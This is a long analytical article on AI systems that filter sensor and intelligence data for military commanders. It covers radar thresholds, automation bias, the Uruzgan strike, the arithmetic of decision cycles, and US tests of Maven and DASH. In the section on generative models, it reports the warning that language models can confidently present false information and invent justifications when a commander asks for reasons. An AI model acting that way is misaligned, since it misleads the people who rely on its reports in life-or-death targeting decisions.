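# AI that filters information for military commanders: speed, overload and automation bias

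## What does a system that filters information for a commander do?

Armed forces collect far more data from radars, drone cameras, satellites, intercepted radio traffic and soldiers' reports than their staffs can read. A commander deciding whether to use force needs a small part of it quickly. Computers have helped to pick out that part for half a century. By 1973, the US Navy was testing automatic radar tracking aboard a destroyer. AI now does a growing share of the work. Supporters expect it to make decisions faster and better informed, while critics point to cases in which people with advanced equipment and little time attacked the wrong target. In the best-known case, the crew of the US cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard.

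Such software is generally called a decision-support system (DSS). It gives a person information, rankings or recommendations but leaves the decision to that person. For example, a DSS might list five suspected rocket launchers for an artillery officer, who then picks one or none. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, which Arthur Holland Michel wrote for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), counts a wide range of tools as DSS, from maps and route planners to biometric matching and programs that estimate the likely effect of a weapon on a target. Most of them do some filtering, which means choosing, ranking, merging or summarising data so that the operator sees only part of what the sensors collected. A filtered headquarters map might show forty enemy vehicles and omit several thousand civilian ones.

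Unlike a DSS, an autonomous weapon selects a target and applies force to it without human intervention. The distinction is less clear in the software, because the same target-recognition program can show targets to an analyst or guide a weapon. In *Transcending weapon systems*, Klaus argues that DSS deserve at least as much scrutiny as autonomous weapons, since they can shape the orders that both soldiers and autonomous weapons receive.

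Four systems in use as of 2026 come up often in this debate. Aegis, the combat system of American cruisers and destroyers, has a radar that can track more than 100 targets, according to the US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System*. Patriot is a ground-based air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors to them. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the US military, combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map and marks possible targets. Delta is Ukraine's shared battle map, which combines drone video, satellite images and reports from troops. Aegis and Patriot have automatic modes in which the crew can only veto a launch, so whether they count as decision support depends on how the crew has set them.

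### From a radar echo to a decision

Air defence at sea is the best-documented case. *Overview of Platforms and Combat Systems* (Bath, 2020) groups the parts of a warship's combat system by whether they detect, control or engage. Information disappears or changes form in all three groups.

To pick out an echo from noise, a radar's processor compares the strength of the signal, s, with a threshold, T, and reports a detection only if s is greater than T. The textbook *Radar System Performance Modeling, Second Edition* describes the result with two probabilities. The probability of detection is the chance that s exceeds T when a target is there, and the probability of false alarm is the chance that s exceeds T when nothing is there. Raising T lowers both, so the screen shows fewer waves and birds but also fewer small or distant aircraft. The operator can't tell from the display that an echo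 fell just short of T. According to *The shield of the fleet* (Watermolen, 2025), a US Navy article, machine learning now does part of this filtering for Aegis and is particularly valuable against cheap drones. The article gives no figure for how many real targets the new filters discard.

The software then has to work out which detections belong together. It groups them into tracks. A track is the record a combat system keeps of one detected object, with its number, position, speed and identity label, such as "Track 4131, 60 km north-east, 450 knots, unknown". Each track should correspond to one physical object, but when several aircraft fly close together, the software may assign a measurement to the wrong one. Other ships and aircraft send their own tracks, which have different delays, biases and gaps, and follow different rules for deciding what an object is. Bath calls reconciling these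 tracks "track management". It produces a single usable picture but removes the disagreement between sources. For example, if two sensors put an aircraft in slightly different places, the picture shows one symbol in one place.

Even the position and speed beside that symbol are estimates. Combat systems smooth the measurements, and the basic rule, in simplified form, is:

new estimate = prediction + g × (measurement − prediction)

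The gain, g, lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the software predicts that an aircraft will be 10.0 km away and the radar measures 10.4 km. With a gain of 0.2 the new estimate is 10.08 km, and with a gain of 0.8 it is 10.32 km. The low gain is better if the difference was noise, but it produces a track that lags behind the aircraft if the aircraft has just turned away. Low gains suit long predictions, such as where a missile will meet its target, while high gains cope better with manoeuvres. Bath notes that most combat systems therefore filter the same measurements differently for different functions.

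The system next gives each object an identity label. One source of evidence is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers with a code. Some IFF modes are only military, while others are also civilian. A frigate that receives a valid encrypted reply from an approaching jet can label it a friend, but a missing reply is weak evidence, because a friend with a broken transponder is as silent as an enemy. The software weighs such evidence using preset rules, which navies call doctrine, that specify what further evidence an identification needs. The result is a single word, such as "hostile" or "friend", even when the evidence is partial. By the standard measures of an air picture, identification is "complete" when every object has a label other than unknown and "accurate" when the labels are right, so a picture can score perfectly for completeness and badly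 for accuracy. Another measure, commonality, is higher when ships hold the same track number, position and identity for an object, which also means that one ship's mistaken label can spread to the others.

Bath found that, as of 2020, systems did little to combine intelligence warnings and general context quantitatively with the ship's own sensor data. An officer who has read that morning's intelligence report has to combine it with the sensor data mentally.

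The software can then rank the tracks, typically by how soon and how seriously each could threaten the ship, and draw them as symbols. A low-ranked track stays in the computer but may appear only in a corner of the display or behind a menu. For the tracks that matter most, the system compares motion, type and identity with doctrine to support the decision to engage, and matches weapons to the target by stock and predicted effectiveness. Watermolen describes Aegis operators selecting the weapon while the computer works out timing, intercept point and firing parameters. The person who approves the launch is therefore judging the final step of a long calculation, usually without seeing the earlier steps.

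### From a satellite image to a target list

An image reaches the commander more slowly, and some information is left out before any software runs, when someone chooses where to point the satellite. A recognition model then compares shapes in the picture with labelled examples from its training data and scores the resemblance. The system drops objects that score below a set threshold, much as a radar drops weak echoes. The score also depends on how closely the new picture resembles the training images. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that finds flooded buildings. If it learned from images of Houston, it would not necessarily perform well in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different.

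Next the software may merge the image with phone locations, social-media posts or intercepted calls. The ICRC report describes this as a shift from measuring things to inferring them. A program might estimate how likely a man is to be an enemy fighter from his social connections as well as a uniform or a weapon. Older rule-based tools always give the same output for the same input, so a user can trace an odd result back to a rule. A machine-learning model builds its own rules from examples and may give different outputs for similar inputs, which makes an odd result harder to explain.

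A recommendation condenses the information further. The ICRC contrasts an output that simply describes a vehicle as an armoured fighting vehicle with one that reports 85% confidence in an enemy tank that poses a threat and proposes long-range artillery. The second output combines four judgements, namely that the vehicle is a tank, that it belongs to the enemy, that it is dangerous and that artillery is the right response. The 85% figure covers the first three together, and the output gives no figure for the choice of artillery. Where different people once handled these questions in turn, the last person may now have only a proposal to approve or reject.

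An image also doesn't show what has changed since the satellite passed. The tank may have moved, and civilians may have come near. Even the established tools for estimating civilian harm cannot always account for such changes, according to US Defense Department guidance that the ICRC report cites.

### Four stages of automation

Psychologists who study automation typically sort these steps using *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which distinguishes four kinds of task that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each task a little or almost entirely, independently of the others.

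| Stage | In air defence | With satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | The radar drops echoes below the threshold | The model marks shapes that resemble vehicles |
| Analysing information | The computer merges tracks and assigns identities | The software adds phone data and ranks the sites |
| Choosing an action | The system proposes a weapon | The system pairs a site with an artillery unit |
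| Carrying it out | The missile flies to the intercept point | The gun fires at the coordinates |

Filtering belongs to the first two stages, so a person still chooses the action, but the filter can narrow that choice. If an officer has time for only the top three items on a ranked list of fifty, the ranking has in effect ruled out the other forty-seven. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. Here, the officer's work moves from searching for targets to judging suggestions.

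Generative models, which produce text, add two things to the second stage. Users can ask questions in ordinary language, such as which enemy units crossed a river overnight, and the software can summarize hundreds of reports. Probasco and colleagues name Palantir's AIP and Scale AI's Donovan as products of this sort. In some demonstrations, one assistant also identifies enemy units, drafts plans and sends commands to a remotely piloted vehicle. Probasco and colleagues object to that breadth because an all-purpose assistant can't be tested as thoroughly as a tool with one defined job, and its conversational manner encourages people to use it for untested tasks.

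A summary written by a language model can leave out an aircraft, just as a radar threshold can, but it can also include a unit that none of the reports mentioned. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, warns that such models can present false information confidently and fabricate justifications for it. A commander who asks for the reasons behind an answer may get reasons that the model made up.

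### The decision cycle and the kill chain

The military case for this software rests largely on speed. The decision cycle is the time from detecting something to acting on it, including every review and approval in between. If a drone films a rocket launcher at 10:00 and the counter-strike leaves at 10:40, the cycle took forty minutes, even if the software recognised the launcher in two seconds.

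Officers usually explain the value of a short decision cycle through the work of John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and former fighter pilot, who described combat as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot sees an enemy turn, interprets it using training and experience, chooses a response and flies it, then observes the result and begins the loop again. The side that completes the loop faster can leave its opponent responding to a situation that has already passed. Filtering affects observing and orienting. Orienting is the more delicate of the two because it is where a person forms situation awareness, which means knowing what is present, what it means and what is likely to happen next. For example, a battalion commander with situation awareness might know that ten tanks are behind a ridge, that they are refuelling for an attack and that they will probably move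 at dawn. Software can report the tanks' number and location fairly reliably, but working out their purpose and when they will move takes inference.

Boyd's loop describes two opponents reacting to each other, while the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result. In the common American version, the steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. A crew might find a launcher on a satellite image, fix its exact position with a drone, follow it, match it with a weapon, fire, and send the drone back to assess the damage. The chain can take weeks in planned operations ("deliberate targeting"), but it runs much faster against targets that appear unexpectedly ("dynamic targeting") and may take seconds in air defence. The ICRC report warns that when the steps follow closely on one another, a small early fault can become a cascading error.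 If a map omits a clinic, the choice of weapon and the estimate of civilian harm both start from a false premise, even if each is correct by its own rules.

### Three problems that are easy to confuse

Overload, haste and misplaced trust have different causes, and a remedy for one may not fix the others, but discussions of error in these systems tend to treat them as one problem.

Information overload occurs when a person receives more information than they can process in the time available and makes worse decisions as a result. For example, an overloaded analyst watching twelve drone feeds might miss a convoy on one of them. Filtering is meant to relieve overload, but it may also affect speed and automation bias.

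Time compression is a reduction in the time people have to check and decide, whether the enemy, the plan or their own tools cause it. A sea-skimming missile that appears on the horizon leaves a ship's crew well under two minutes to respond, even if little else is on the screen. Tools are a less obvious cause. Klaus expects that a fast decision support system will set the normal pace of a headquarters, and that an officer who stops to verify its output will come to look like an obstacle. US Army guidance on preventing civilian casualties, which the ICRC cites, recognises deliberately slowing down, or "tactical patience", as a way to reduce them.

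Automation bias is the tendency to give an automated output more weight than its reliability warrants, as when a watch officer believes a "hostile" label over a colleague who has good evidence against it. It can occur even when the officer has only one contact on the screen and an hour to assess it. It leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, for instance by firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer has labelled an enemy missile. An omission error is failing to notice or act because the automation gave no alert, as when a sentry ignores the sound of a drone because the warning panel is dark.

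People also make the opposite error, algorithm aversion, which is rejecting automated advice that is better than their own judgement. An air-defence crew that dismisses the first real alarm after a week of false ones may be doing this. Whether overruling the computer shows good judgement, or accepting its advice shows bias, depends on how reliable the advice was, which the person at the screen often has no way of knowing.

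## Does filtering relieve information overload, and what does it hide?

By 2010 the US Air Force was struggling to keep up with its own drone video. *Military Deluged in Intelligence From Drones*, a news report from January of that year, said that Reaper drones, which carried a single camera, would soon record in ten directions at once and later in as many as 65. Lieutenant General David Deptula, the Air Force's top intelligence official, warned that it could soon be "swimming in sensors and drowning in data". The Air Force was adding 2,500 analysts and installing a $500 million computer system that would automatically send alerts with highlight clips. A year later, ClearanceJobs' *Data Overload Bogging Down Military* (2011) put the growth in surveillance data since September 2001 at 1,600%. The number of analysts could hardly grow at that rate, so people or software had to select what the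 analysts would look at.

### Why more information can make a decision worse

A person can follow only about one stream closely at a time. An analyst reading a chat message isn't watching the video, and has to work out what has moved after looking back. If thirty messages arrive in ten minutes and each takes ten seconds to read and answer, the analyst spends half of those ten minutes not watching the video, plus the time it takes to catch up after each interruption. Irrelevant messages take almost as much time as relevant ones, because the analyst has to read them to know they are irrelevant.

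Relevant information can also fail to help. Marusich and colleagues (2016) review several experiments on this in *Effects of Information Availability on Command-and-Control Decision Making*. In one, Nadav-Greenberg and Joslyn asked people to decide whether to salt a town's roads, given the forecast overnight temperature. Those who could call up every kind of extra information, such as the probability of freezing, did worse than those who received a fixed selection. In another, Chewning and Harrell asked people to predict a firm's financial distress from four, six or eight indicators. About a third showed signs of overload, leaving some indicators unused and deciding less consistently.

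Marusich and colleagues then tested something closer to a headquarters. They gave 24 civilian employees of the US Army Research Laboratory a map of 14 by 14 squares and four units to move around it. A new hidden target appeared every 15 seconds, and text reports gave the square where someone had sighted it. Each report had a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong report was off by exactly one square. Participants received one, five or nine reports per target, depending on the round. The extra reports were useful because participants could combine them. If one report put the target at C7 and another at C9, it had to be at C8.

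People took an average of 19.1 seconds to capture a target with one report and 21.1 seconds with either five or nine, a difference small enough to be chance. An algorithm that combined the same reports perfectly was much faster with five reports than with one, though it gained less from going from five to nine. The extra reports therefore contained useful information, but participants got no measurable benefit from it. They didn't have to remember earlier reports, which all stayed on the screen, so the difficulty seems to lie in combining reports while new targets keep appearing. Because the experiment had only 24 participants, it is better evidence that extra reports brought no large gain than that they did harm.

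The second experiment used 28 pairs of students. One member of each pair read the intelligence reports and marked likely locations, and the other directed the units. In some pairs both people saw everything, while in others each saw only what their own role required. Sharing everything made no significant difference to capture times, but those who shared rated their own situation awareness lower (3.04 against 3.32 on a four-point scale) and trusted their partners less (3.42 against 3.76). Marusich and colleagues concede that these self-ratings may reflect confidence more than actual awareness. But the pairs' behaviour gives some support to the idea of overload. In some shared rounds, the person directing the units acted well ahead of the partner on some targets and well behind on others, and those rounds were slower. Marusich and colleagues think these people were trying to do both jobs.

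Having less information can also lead to worse decisions. Gwynne and Kelly, in *Communication Interrupt Effects on Tactical Decisions*, drew on observations of naval exercises in which data links failed or sources conflicted. People ignored other sources that could have helped, and they often decided late or acted on a wrong assessment. A filter therefore has to remove the right information, and its users are badly placed to tell whether it has.

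### The Uruzgan strike

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles carrying more than 30 civilians in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan. A Predator drone had been watching the vehicles for more than three hours. The official summary, U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), gives up to 23 dead and 12 injured. The Los Angeles Times (2011) gave at least 15 dead, while Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (1)* notes that the US Army made 23 compensation payments to the families of the dead.

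Information about the convoy passed through several people. A crew in Nevada flew the drone. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and sent the crew typed messages describing what they saw. The crew radioed its own version to an air controller in the village of Khod, who was with the Special Forces commander. A command post in Kandahar also had the video on a large screen. In *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, published on Geographical Imaginations, the geographer Derek Gregory used the investigation file to reconstruct the messages almost minute by minute.

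At 05:36 the screeners reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later, two. The crew didn't believe it. One man doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot then told the controller about a possible rifle and two "possible children". He later told investigators that the crew added "possible" when it was unsure of a screener's report. At 05:41, after seeing what looked like a scuffle in the back of a truck, he reported the potential use of human shields without consulting the screeners.

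The vehicles later turned west. The chief screener had been following them on a digital map, and at 07:10 she wrote to the crew that the vehicles seemed to be leaving the area. She then added that they were too far from the American and Afghan troops to be flanking them (moving round to attack from the side). The crew replied that it was too soon to tell and that passing jets had spooked the convoy. The controller had already wondered aloud whether the vehicles were trying to avoid contact, but he never learned that the analysts thought so.

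The screeners also made mistakes, so better relaying would not have given the commander an accurate picture. At around 07:30 they counted 21 men of military age, two possible children and no women, although women were in the vehicles. But hearing about the two possible children would have given him reason to hesitate. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010), he believed that the convoy held only armed insurgents. His controller had heard about the children but answered that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The helicopter crews stopped firing when they saw brightly coloured clothing.

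Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew had reported inaccurately and ignored or downplayed signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also blamed the command posts for failing to give the commander evidence and analysis indicating that the vehicles were not hostile. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more.

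*In New Military, Data Overload Can Be Deadly* (Shanker and Richtel, 2011) reports that officials later offered overload as a deeper cause, and describes the drone crew watching video while taking part in dozens of message and radio exchanges. Overload probably contributed, but it explains the central mistake poorly, because the crew noticed the messages about children, read them out and disputed them. When the passengers got out without rifles, the crew assumed they had left the rifles in the vehicles. *Compliance Trap* (Holder, 2022) describes how the search for weapons, the phrase "military-aged males" and the idea of flanking shaped what people saw on the screen. A tool that halved the number of messages would have left those expectations in place and might have removed the messages about children.

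Haste is also an incomplete explanation. ClearanceJobs quotes the view that the mistake was avoidable "if we had just slowed things down and thought deliberately". But the ground commander had let the situation develop for several hours, which McHale praised, and the convoy stood still for half an hour or more while its passengers made repairs. Few people used that time to question the story. The junior officer on night duty in Kandahar had been in the job for three weeks, and his log has no entries for two hours from 05:36. He didn't wake his superiors. In Florida, a supervisor doubled the number of screeners watching the video, but they were still limited by the drone's narrow field of view.

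A later strike, in Kabul on 29 August 2021, followed a similar course. *Fact Sheet Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in AFG* (2021), an official US summary, attributes the strike mainly to how people interpreted intelligence and the movements of a car and its driver over eight hours. They judged the car an imminent threat. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

### What a threshold costs

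At Uruzgan people did most of the filtering. When software filters by score and threshold, the losses are easier to calculate.

Suppose that sensors report 10,000 contacts in a day and 20 of them are hostile. The filter flags 95% of hostile contacts and 1% of harmless ones. It therefore shows the operator 19 of the 20 hostile contacts and about 100 of the 9,980 harmless ones. The share of flagged contacts that are really hostile is:

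(20 × 0.95) / (20 × 0.95 + 9,980 × 0.01) = 19 / 118.8 ≈ 16%

The filter reduces the number of contacts the operator sees from 10,000 to about 119. About 84% of those shown are harmless, even though the filter wrongly flags only one harmless contact in a hundred, because harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 499 to 1. On a quiet day with only two hostile contacts, the screen would look much the same, with about 102 contacts, but only about 2% of them would be hostile.

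The filter hides one hostile contact. Lowering the threshold would probably reveal it, but would also let through more harmless contacts to check. The table shows four settings of the same imaginary filter, assuming that the scores of hostile and harmless contacts follow two bell curves of equal width. The last column assumes that each contact takes 30 seconds to check.

| Threshold | Hostile flagged | Harmless flagged | Contacts shown | Share hostile | Hostile never shown | Time to check |
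|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99% | 5% | 519 | 4% | 0.2 on average | 4 h 20 min |
| Medium | 95% | 1% | 119 | 16% | 1 | 1 h |
| High | 81% | 0.1% | 26 | 62% | 4 | 13 min |
| Very high | 60% | 0.01% | 13 | 92% | 8 | 7 min |

The last setting leaves out eight of the 20 hostile contacts, but an operator might well prefer it because almost every alert is right and the list takes only a few minutes to check. The operator can learn from experience how often the alerts are false, but usually discovers a miss only when the missed contact does something.

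The right alert threshold depends on the harm each kind of mistake can do and the time available for checking. A ship's crew may accept hundreds of false alerts to avoid missing one anti-ship missile, if somebody checks them before firing. In a strike on a village, a false alert that passes the check can kill a family. Four hours of checking is reasonable in a planned operation but impossible in air defence, where a low threshold would overload the operator again.

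### What a summary removes

A ranked list leaves out whole items, but the ones that remain can keep their details. An officer can open the third entry and see that it came from a drone at 06:10. A written summary merges the items, which can remove details that look minor.

Suppose an informant reports armed trucks at a bridge on Monday evening. A second agency passes on the same informant's story on Tuesday morning, and an hour later a drone operator looks at the bridge and sees two trucks but no weapons. A summary might read, "Several sources report armed trucks at the bridge." This counts one informant as several sources and presents Monday evening's sighting as current. It also omits that the drone operator saw no weapons, and gives no sign of uncertainty. Every word has some basis in the reports, so someone who reads only the summary has no reason to object.

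The messages at Uruzgan lost the same kinds of detail. The crew failed to pass on the chief screener's dissenting view that the convoy was leaving. The origin of a judgement also became unclear. The screeners were supposed to supply the judgement and the pilot to pass it on, but at one point he expected their messages to agree with him, so anyone hearing the result might have counted one opinion as two.

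The wording of a request also changed as it was passed on. The ground commander had asked for an "AirTIC", a precautionary request that brings aircraft closer in case fighting starts. By the time it reached the helicopter base, it had become a "TIC", troops in contact, which means that fighting is already under way. The helicopter crews took off believing that 35 to 50 Taliban were closing in on the Americans. According to an account reproduced in the Dead Wild Roses blog post *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015), they then heard of at least three weapons and 21 military-age males, and nobody mentioned adolescents or children. All these losses occurred between people, so they are only indirect evidence about AI summaries, but they show that a small change in wording can change the meaning.

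Keeping such details helps only if they are right and the reader can use them. Marusich and colleagues tested this with two intelligence sources, one right 90% of the time and the other 10%. Pairs captured a target in 11.2 seconds on average when the screen labelled the sources correctly, 13.2 seconds without labels and 17.0 seconds when the labels were reversed. Reversed labels made people significantly slower than correct labels or none, but the benefit of correct labels over none was too small to rule out chance. A summary that calls a poor source reliable could therefore do more damage than one that leaves its sources out.

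Uncertainty is hard to present even when the software has calculated it. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* argues that military decision-support systems lack an effective way to display uncertainty, and that this limits the situation awareness they can provide. Designers can attach the original reports to each sentence of a summary so that a doubtful reader can check them, but the summary saves time only because readers usually don't check.

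### Whether the operator is better off

The case for filtering is strong when contacts greatly outnumber the people who could check them. In the example above, an unaided operator who spent an hour checking 120 contacts at random would find, on average, about 0.25 hostile contacts. The filter would show the same operator 19 in that hour. Experienced staff would do better than chance because they know where to look, but they would also be filtering, by habits that nobody has measured. The algorithm in the experiment by Marusich and colleagues also shows that software can get value from reports that people don't use.

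However, that algorithm had the advantage of working from a known error rate, with half the reports right and the others off by one square. Nobody knows a wartime informant's error rate so exactly. Probasco and colleagues cite research showing that few tactical models, apart from those based on physics, have ever been adequately validated. They add that some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data. A thousand tosses can show that a coin is fair but not how it will land next, and an enemy's next move may be similarly unpredictable.

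The more serious objection is that operators cannot check what they never see. In the example, the filter rejects about 9,881 contacts, one of which is hostile. An operator who checked 100 rejected contacts at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. A filter's misses are also unlikely to be random. CSET warns that sensor availability and enemy deception can both skew the data. Two tired analysts tend to miss different things, but a filter that fails to recognise a launcher under a new kind of camouflage will probably fail every time, in every headquarters that uses it.

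On balance, filtering is worth having for large volumes of data, as long as somebody keeps measuring what it misses, because the display gives almost no warning of missed contacts. If the enemy changed its vehicles and the filter's detection rate fell from 95% to 60%, the operator would see about 112 contacts a day instead of 119, and the filter would miss eight hostile contacts a day instead of one.

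## Does machine-curated information shorten the decision cycle?

A filter that reduces 10,000 contacts to about 119 saves its operator a lot of checking, but the commander may not decide any sooner, because the decision cycle also includes everything that happens after the operator finds something. People who write about speed often conflate three claims: that a single step, such as searching satellite images, takes less time; that the whole cycle from detection to action gets shorter; and that the decisions get better. A faster cycle can still produce a bad decision, such as firing a missile within five minutes of a detection at a fuel lorry that the software mistook for a rocket launcher.

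Most of the published figures concern single steps, and nearly all of them come from the armed forces that use the software.

### What one faster step does to a sixty-minute cycle

Suppose a headquarters takes 60 minutes to get from sensor data to a strike. Its staff spend 30 minutes finding a target and merging the information about it, 10 reviewing the result, 10 on legal and civilian-harm checks, 5 getting approval and 5 carrying out the strike. If new software does the finding and merging in 1 minute, that step becomes thirty times faster, but the full cycle still takes 31 minutes, which is less than twice as fast as before.

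Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law. If a step takes up a share p of the total time and becomes k times faster, then:

speed-up of the whole = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Finding targets takes half of the decision cycle (p = 0.5), and the software does it 30 times faster (k = 30), so the whole cycle runs about 1.9 times faster. Even software that found targets instantly would only double the speed. To go further, the headquarters has to shorten the remaining work, most of which is checking.

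| Change (each row adds to the one above) | Length of cycle | Times faster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 min | 1 |
| Finding and merging take 1 minute | 31 min | 1.9 |
| Review takes 1 minute | 22 min | 2.7 |
| Legal and civilian-harm checks take 1 minute | 13 min | 4.6 |
| Approval takes 1 minute | 9 min | 6.7 |

A tenfold speedup would cut a 60-minute targeting cycle to six minutes. Since the strike itself takes five minutes, that would leave one minute for everything else. So a claim that AI has made targeting ten times faster either covers only part of the cycle or implies that the checks have become much shorter too.

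The table follows a single target, but software that finds a candidate in one minute can find another in the next. Previously, one search team produced two candidates an hour, which gave the reviewers 20 minutes of work. If candidates now arrive every minute, the reviewers get 600 minutes of work each hour. To keep up, the headquarters needs ten review teams, ten more for the legal and civilian-harm checks, five people to give approval and five units to strike. In practice it needs a few more, because candidates arrive in clumps and teams that are always busy never clear a backlog.

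With only one review team, the headquarters clears six candidates an hour while 60 arrive. After the first hour, about 54 are waiting, and the next one to arrive will wait nine hours for its review to begin. Its full cycle will take about nine and a half hours, up from one hour before.

The headquarters could hire more reviewers, but trained ones are scarce. It could raise the threshold so that the software shows fewer candidates, but it would then miss more real targets. The quickest remedy is to review each candidate in one minute instead of ten. A team that can see 54 cases waiting will probably speed up without being ordered to, and it will then be less likely to notice that a target is wrong.

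### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known figure about the Maven Smart System compares staff numbers, though people sometimes quote it as a measure of time. It comes from exercises held by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, a headquarters that deploys to crises at short notice. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the corps, with Maven and roughly 20 people, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets during the 2003 Iraq war. That cell had more than 2,000 people and a reputation as the most efficient in US military history.

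Probasco gives no time per target for either group, and she doesn't define "performance", which could mean targets per day, minutes per target or the share of targets correctly identified. Her subject was how the Army built the system, so she deliberately left out the details of its use. She relied on interviews with soldiers, Pentagon officials and contractors, and on watching one exercise in June 2023. The exercises began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the Iraq cell worked in a war, against people who were trying to hide.

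*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco for the statement that the corps reduced the time needed for accurate targeting "by a factor of 100". Probasco's comparison was between staffs of 2,000 and 20 people, so the paper probably mistakes a ratio of people for a ratio of time. CSET, which published Probasco's report, repeated the comparison in 2026 as one of team size. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes the comparison and fairly describes it as the most striking public measure of Maven's productivity.

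Twenty people could take as long over each target as 2,000 did, in which case the Army has reduced its salary bill without speeding up decisions. Needing fewer people could still shorten the cycle indirectly if a headquarters that no longer needs hundreds of them to gather data trained some as reviewers instead of moving them all to other work. The extra reviewers would shorten the queue in the example above.

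Army leaders also hoped that Maven would help firing units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to dismiss a target as well as to strike one. Probasco reports this as a goal that nobody in her account had achieved. It would require one decision every 3.6 seconds, so a team of 20 doing nothing else could give each decision 72 seconds of one person's time. That may be enough to dismiss an obvious tractor, but if a team had to spend ten minutes reviewing each candidate, the work would take 167 teams.

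Probasco gives no error rates to show whether the decisions improved. She describes soldiers who noticed that an algorithm performed worse when the weather changed and got the developers to improve it, and operators who switched algorithms off when accuracy fell. Those operators were paying attention, but the examples don't show how many faults they missed.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

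The most detailed public figures on machine-made plans come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), a series of experiments the US Air Force has run since 2025. Software companies get about two weeks to build a tool for one part of battle management (assigning aircraft, weapons and sensors to tasks as a battle unfolds). Military staff then work through simulated problems with and without the tools. After DASH-1, in summer 2025, the Air Force claimed a sevenfold gain in speed with no more mistakes than people made, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

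The Air Force's DASH-2 wargame, in July 2025, tested tools that choose the best available weapon for an identified target. Accounts of the gain in speed differ. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, put it at 16 times in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told Breaking Defense that staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds, which makes the software about 400 times faster per plan. None of the accounts explains the difference. Both figures cover only one of the 52 choices into which the Air Force divides command and control.

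The tools also produced far more options than people did. According to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. A battle manager who spent ten seconds on each solution would need about 50 minutes per problem. The tools therefore ranked their suggestions, and the lower-ranked ones are useful only if someone looks at them.

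Officials described the software's error rate as similar to that of people, but the published accounts give no human error rate for DASH-2. According to those accounts, about 70% of one tool's recommendations were valid, and a single correction to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%. Claude was more guarded, saying that the machine-made plans "weren't necessarily completely viable" and that people would have to check them for the foreseeable future. The faults were subtle, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather, and spotting them takes expertise. If an expert needs two minutes per plan, checking ten plans takes 20 minutes, which is longer than the staff took to write three by hand.

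DASH-3, in September 2025, offers the strongest evidence that software can improve plans as well as speed them up. Participants had to write complete courses of action, such as a bomber's route along with its refuelling, escorts and suppression of enemy air defences. Henley's official account in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that human planners took about 19 minutes and that 48% of their options were viable and tactically valid. The software took under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options met that standard.

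The comparison is less fair than it looks. The 97% figure is for the best of several tools, chosen afterwards, while the 48% figure covers all the human planners. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds that the Air Force itself judged the plans, and neither account gives the criteria. The company behind the best tool had reworked all the briefing material in advance so that its software could read it. The human planners had one hour to work, about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents to remember, and problems that the organisers had deliberately chosen from outside their normal training. One planner, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare.

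Some of these conditions are realistic, however, because planners in a real war would also be under pressure and facing problems they had not practised. The tool also has a real advantage in that, as Ohlund put it, "the computer does not forget". The result supports only the conclusion that a well-prepared tool wrote better plans than stressed staff working outside their specialities. It doesn't show how the tool would compare with experienced planners on familiar work, or how the plans would have turned out. Weather entered the scenario only when organisers announced its effects by hand. Ohlund also told Breaking Defense that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

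In May 2026 an Air Force experiment called MASH came closer to testing a whole decision cycle. It linked three tools, which proposed what to do about a target, matched weapons to it and planned the supporting forces, but it didn't automate approval. In *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, Henley quotes Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, as saying that one tasking had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that with the tool they completed five or six in the same time. This suggests a real gain across several linked steps, but it is one participant's estimate, and some of the improvement may have come from the team's week of practice. In *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (DefenseScoop, 2026), Ohlund said that early trends showed a significant acceleration but that analysis of the data was still going on. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint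 C2 with AI, Space Force integration* reports a significantly faster kill chain in the latest DASH experiment but gives neither times nor the share of plans that were workable.

### Claims from the wars in Iran and Ukraine
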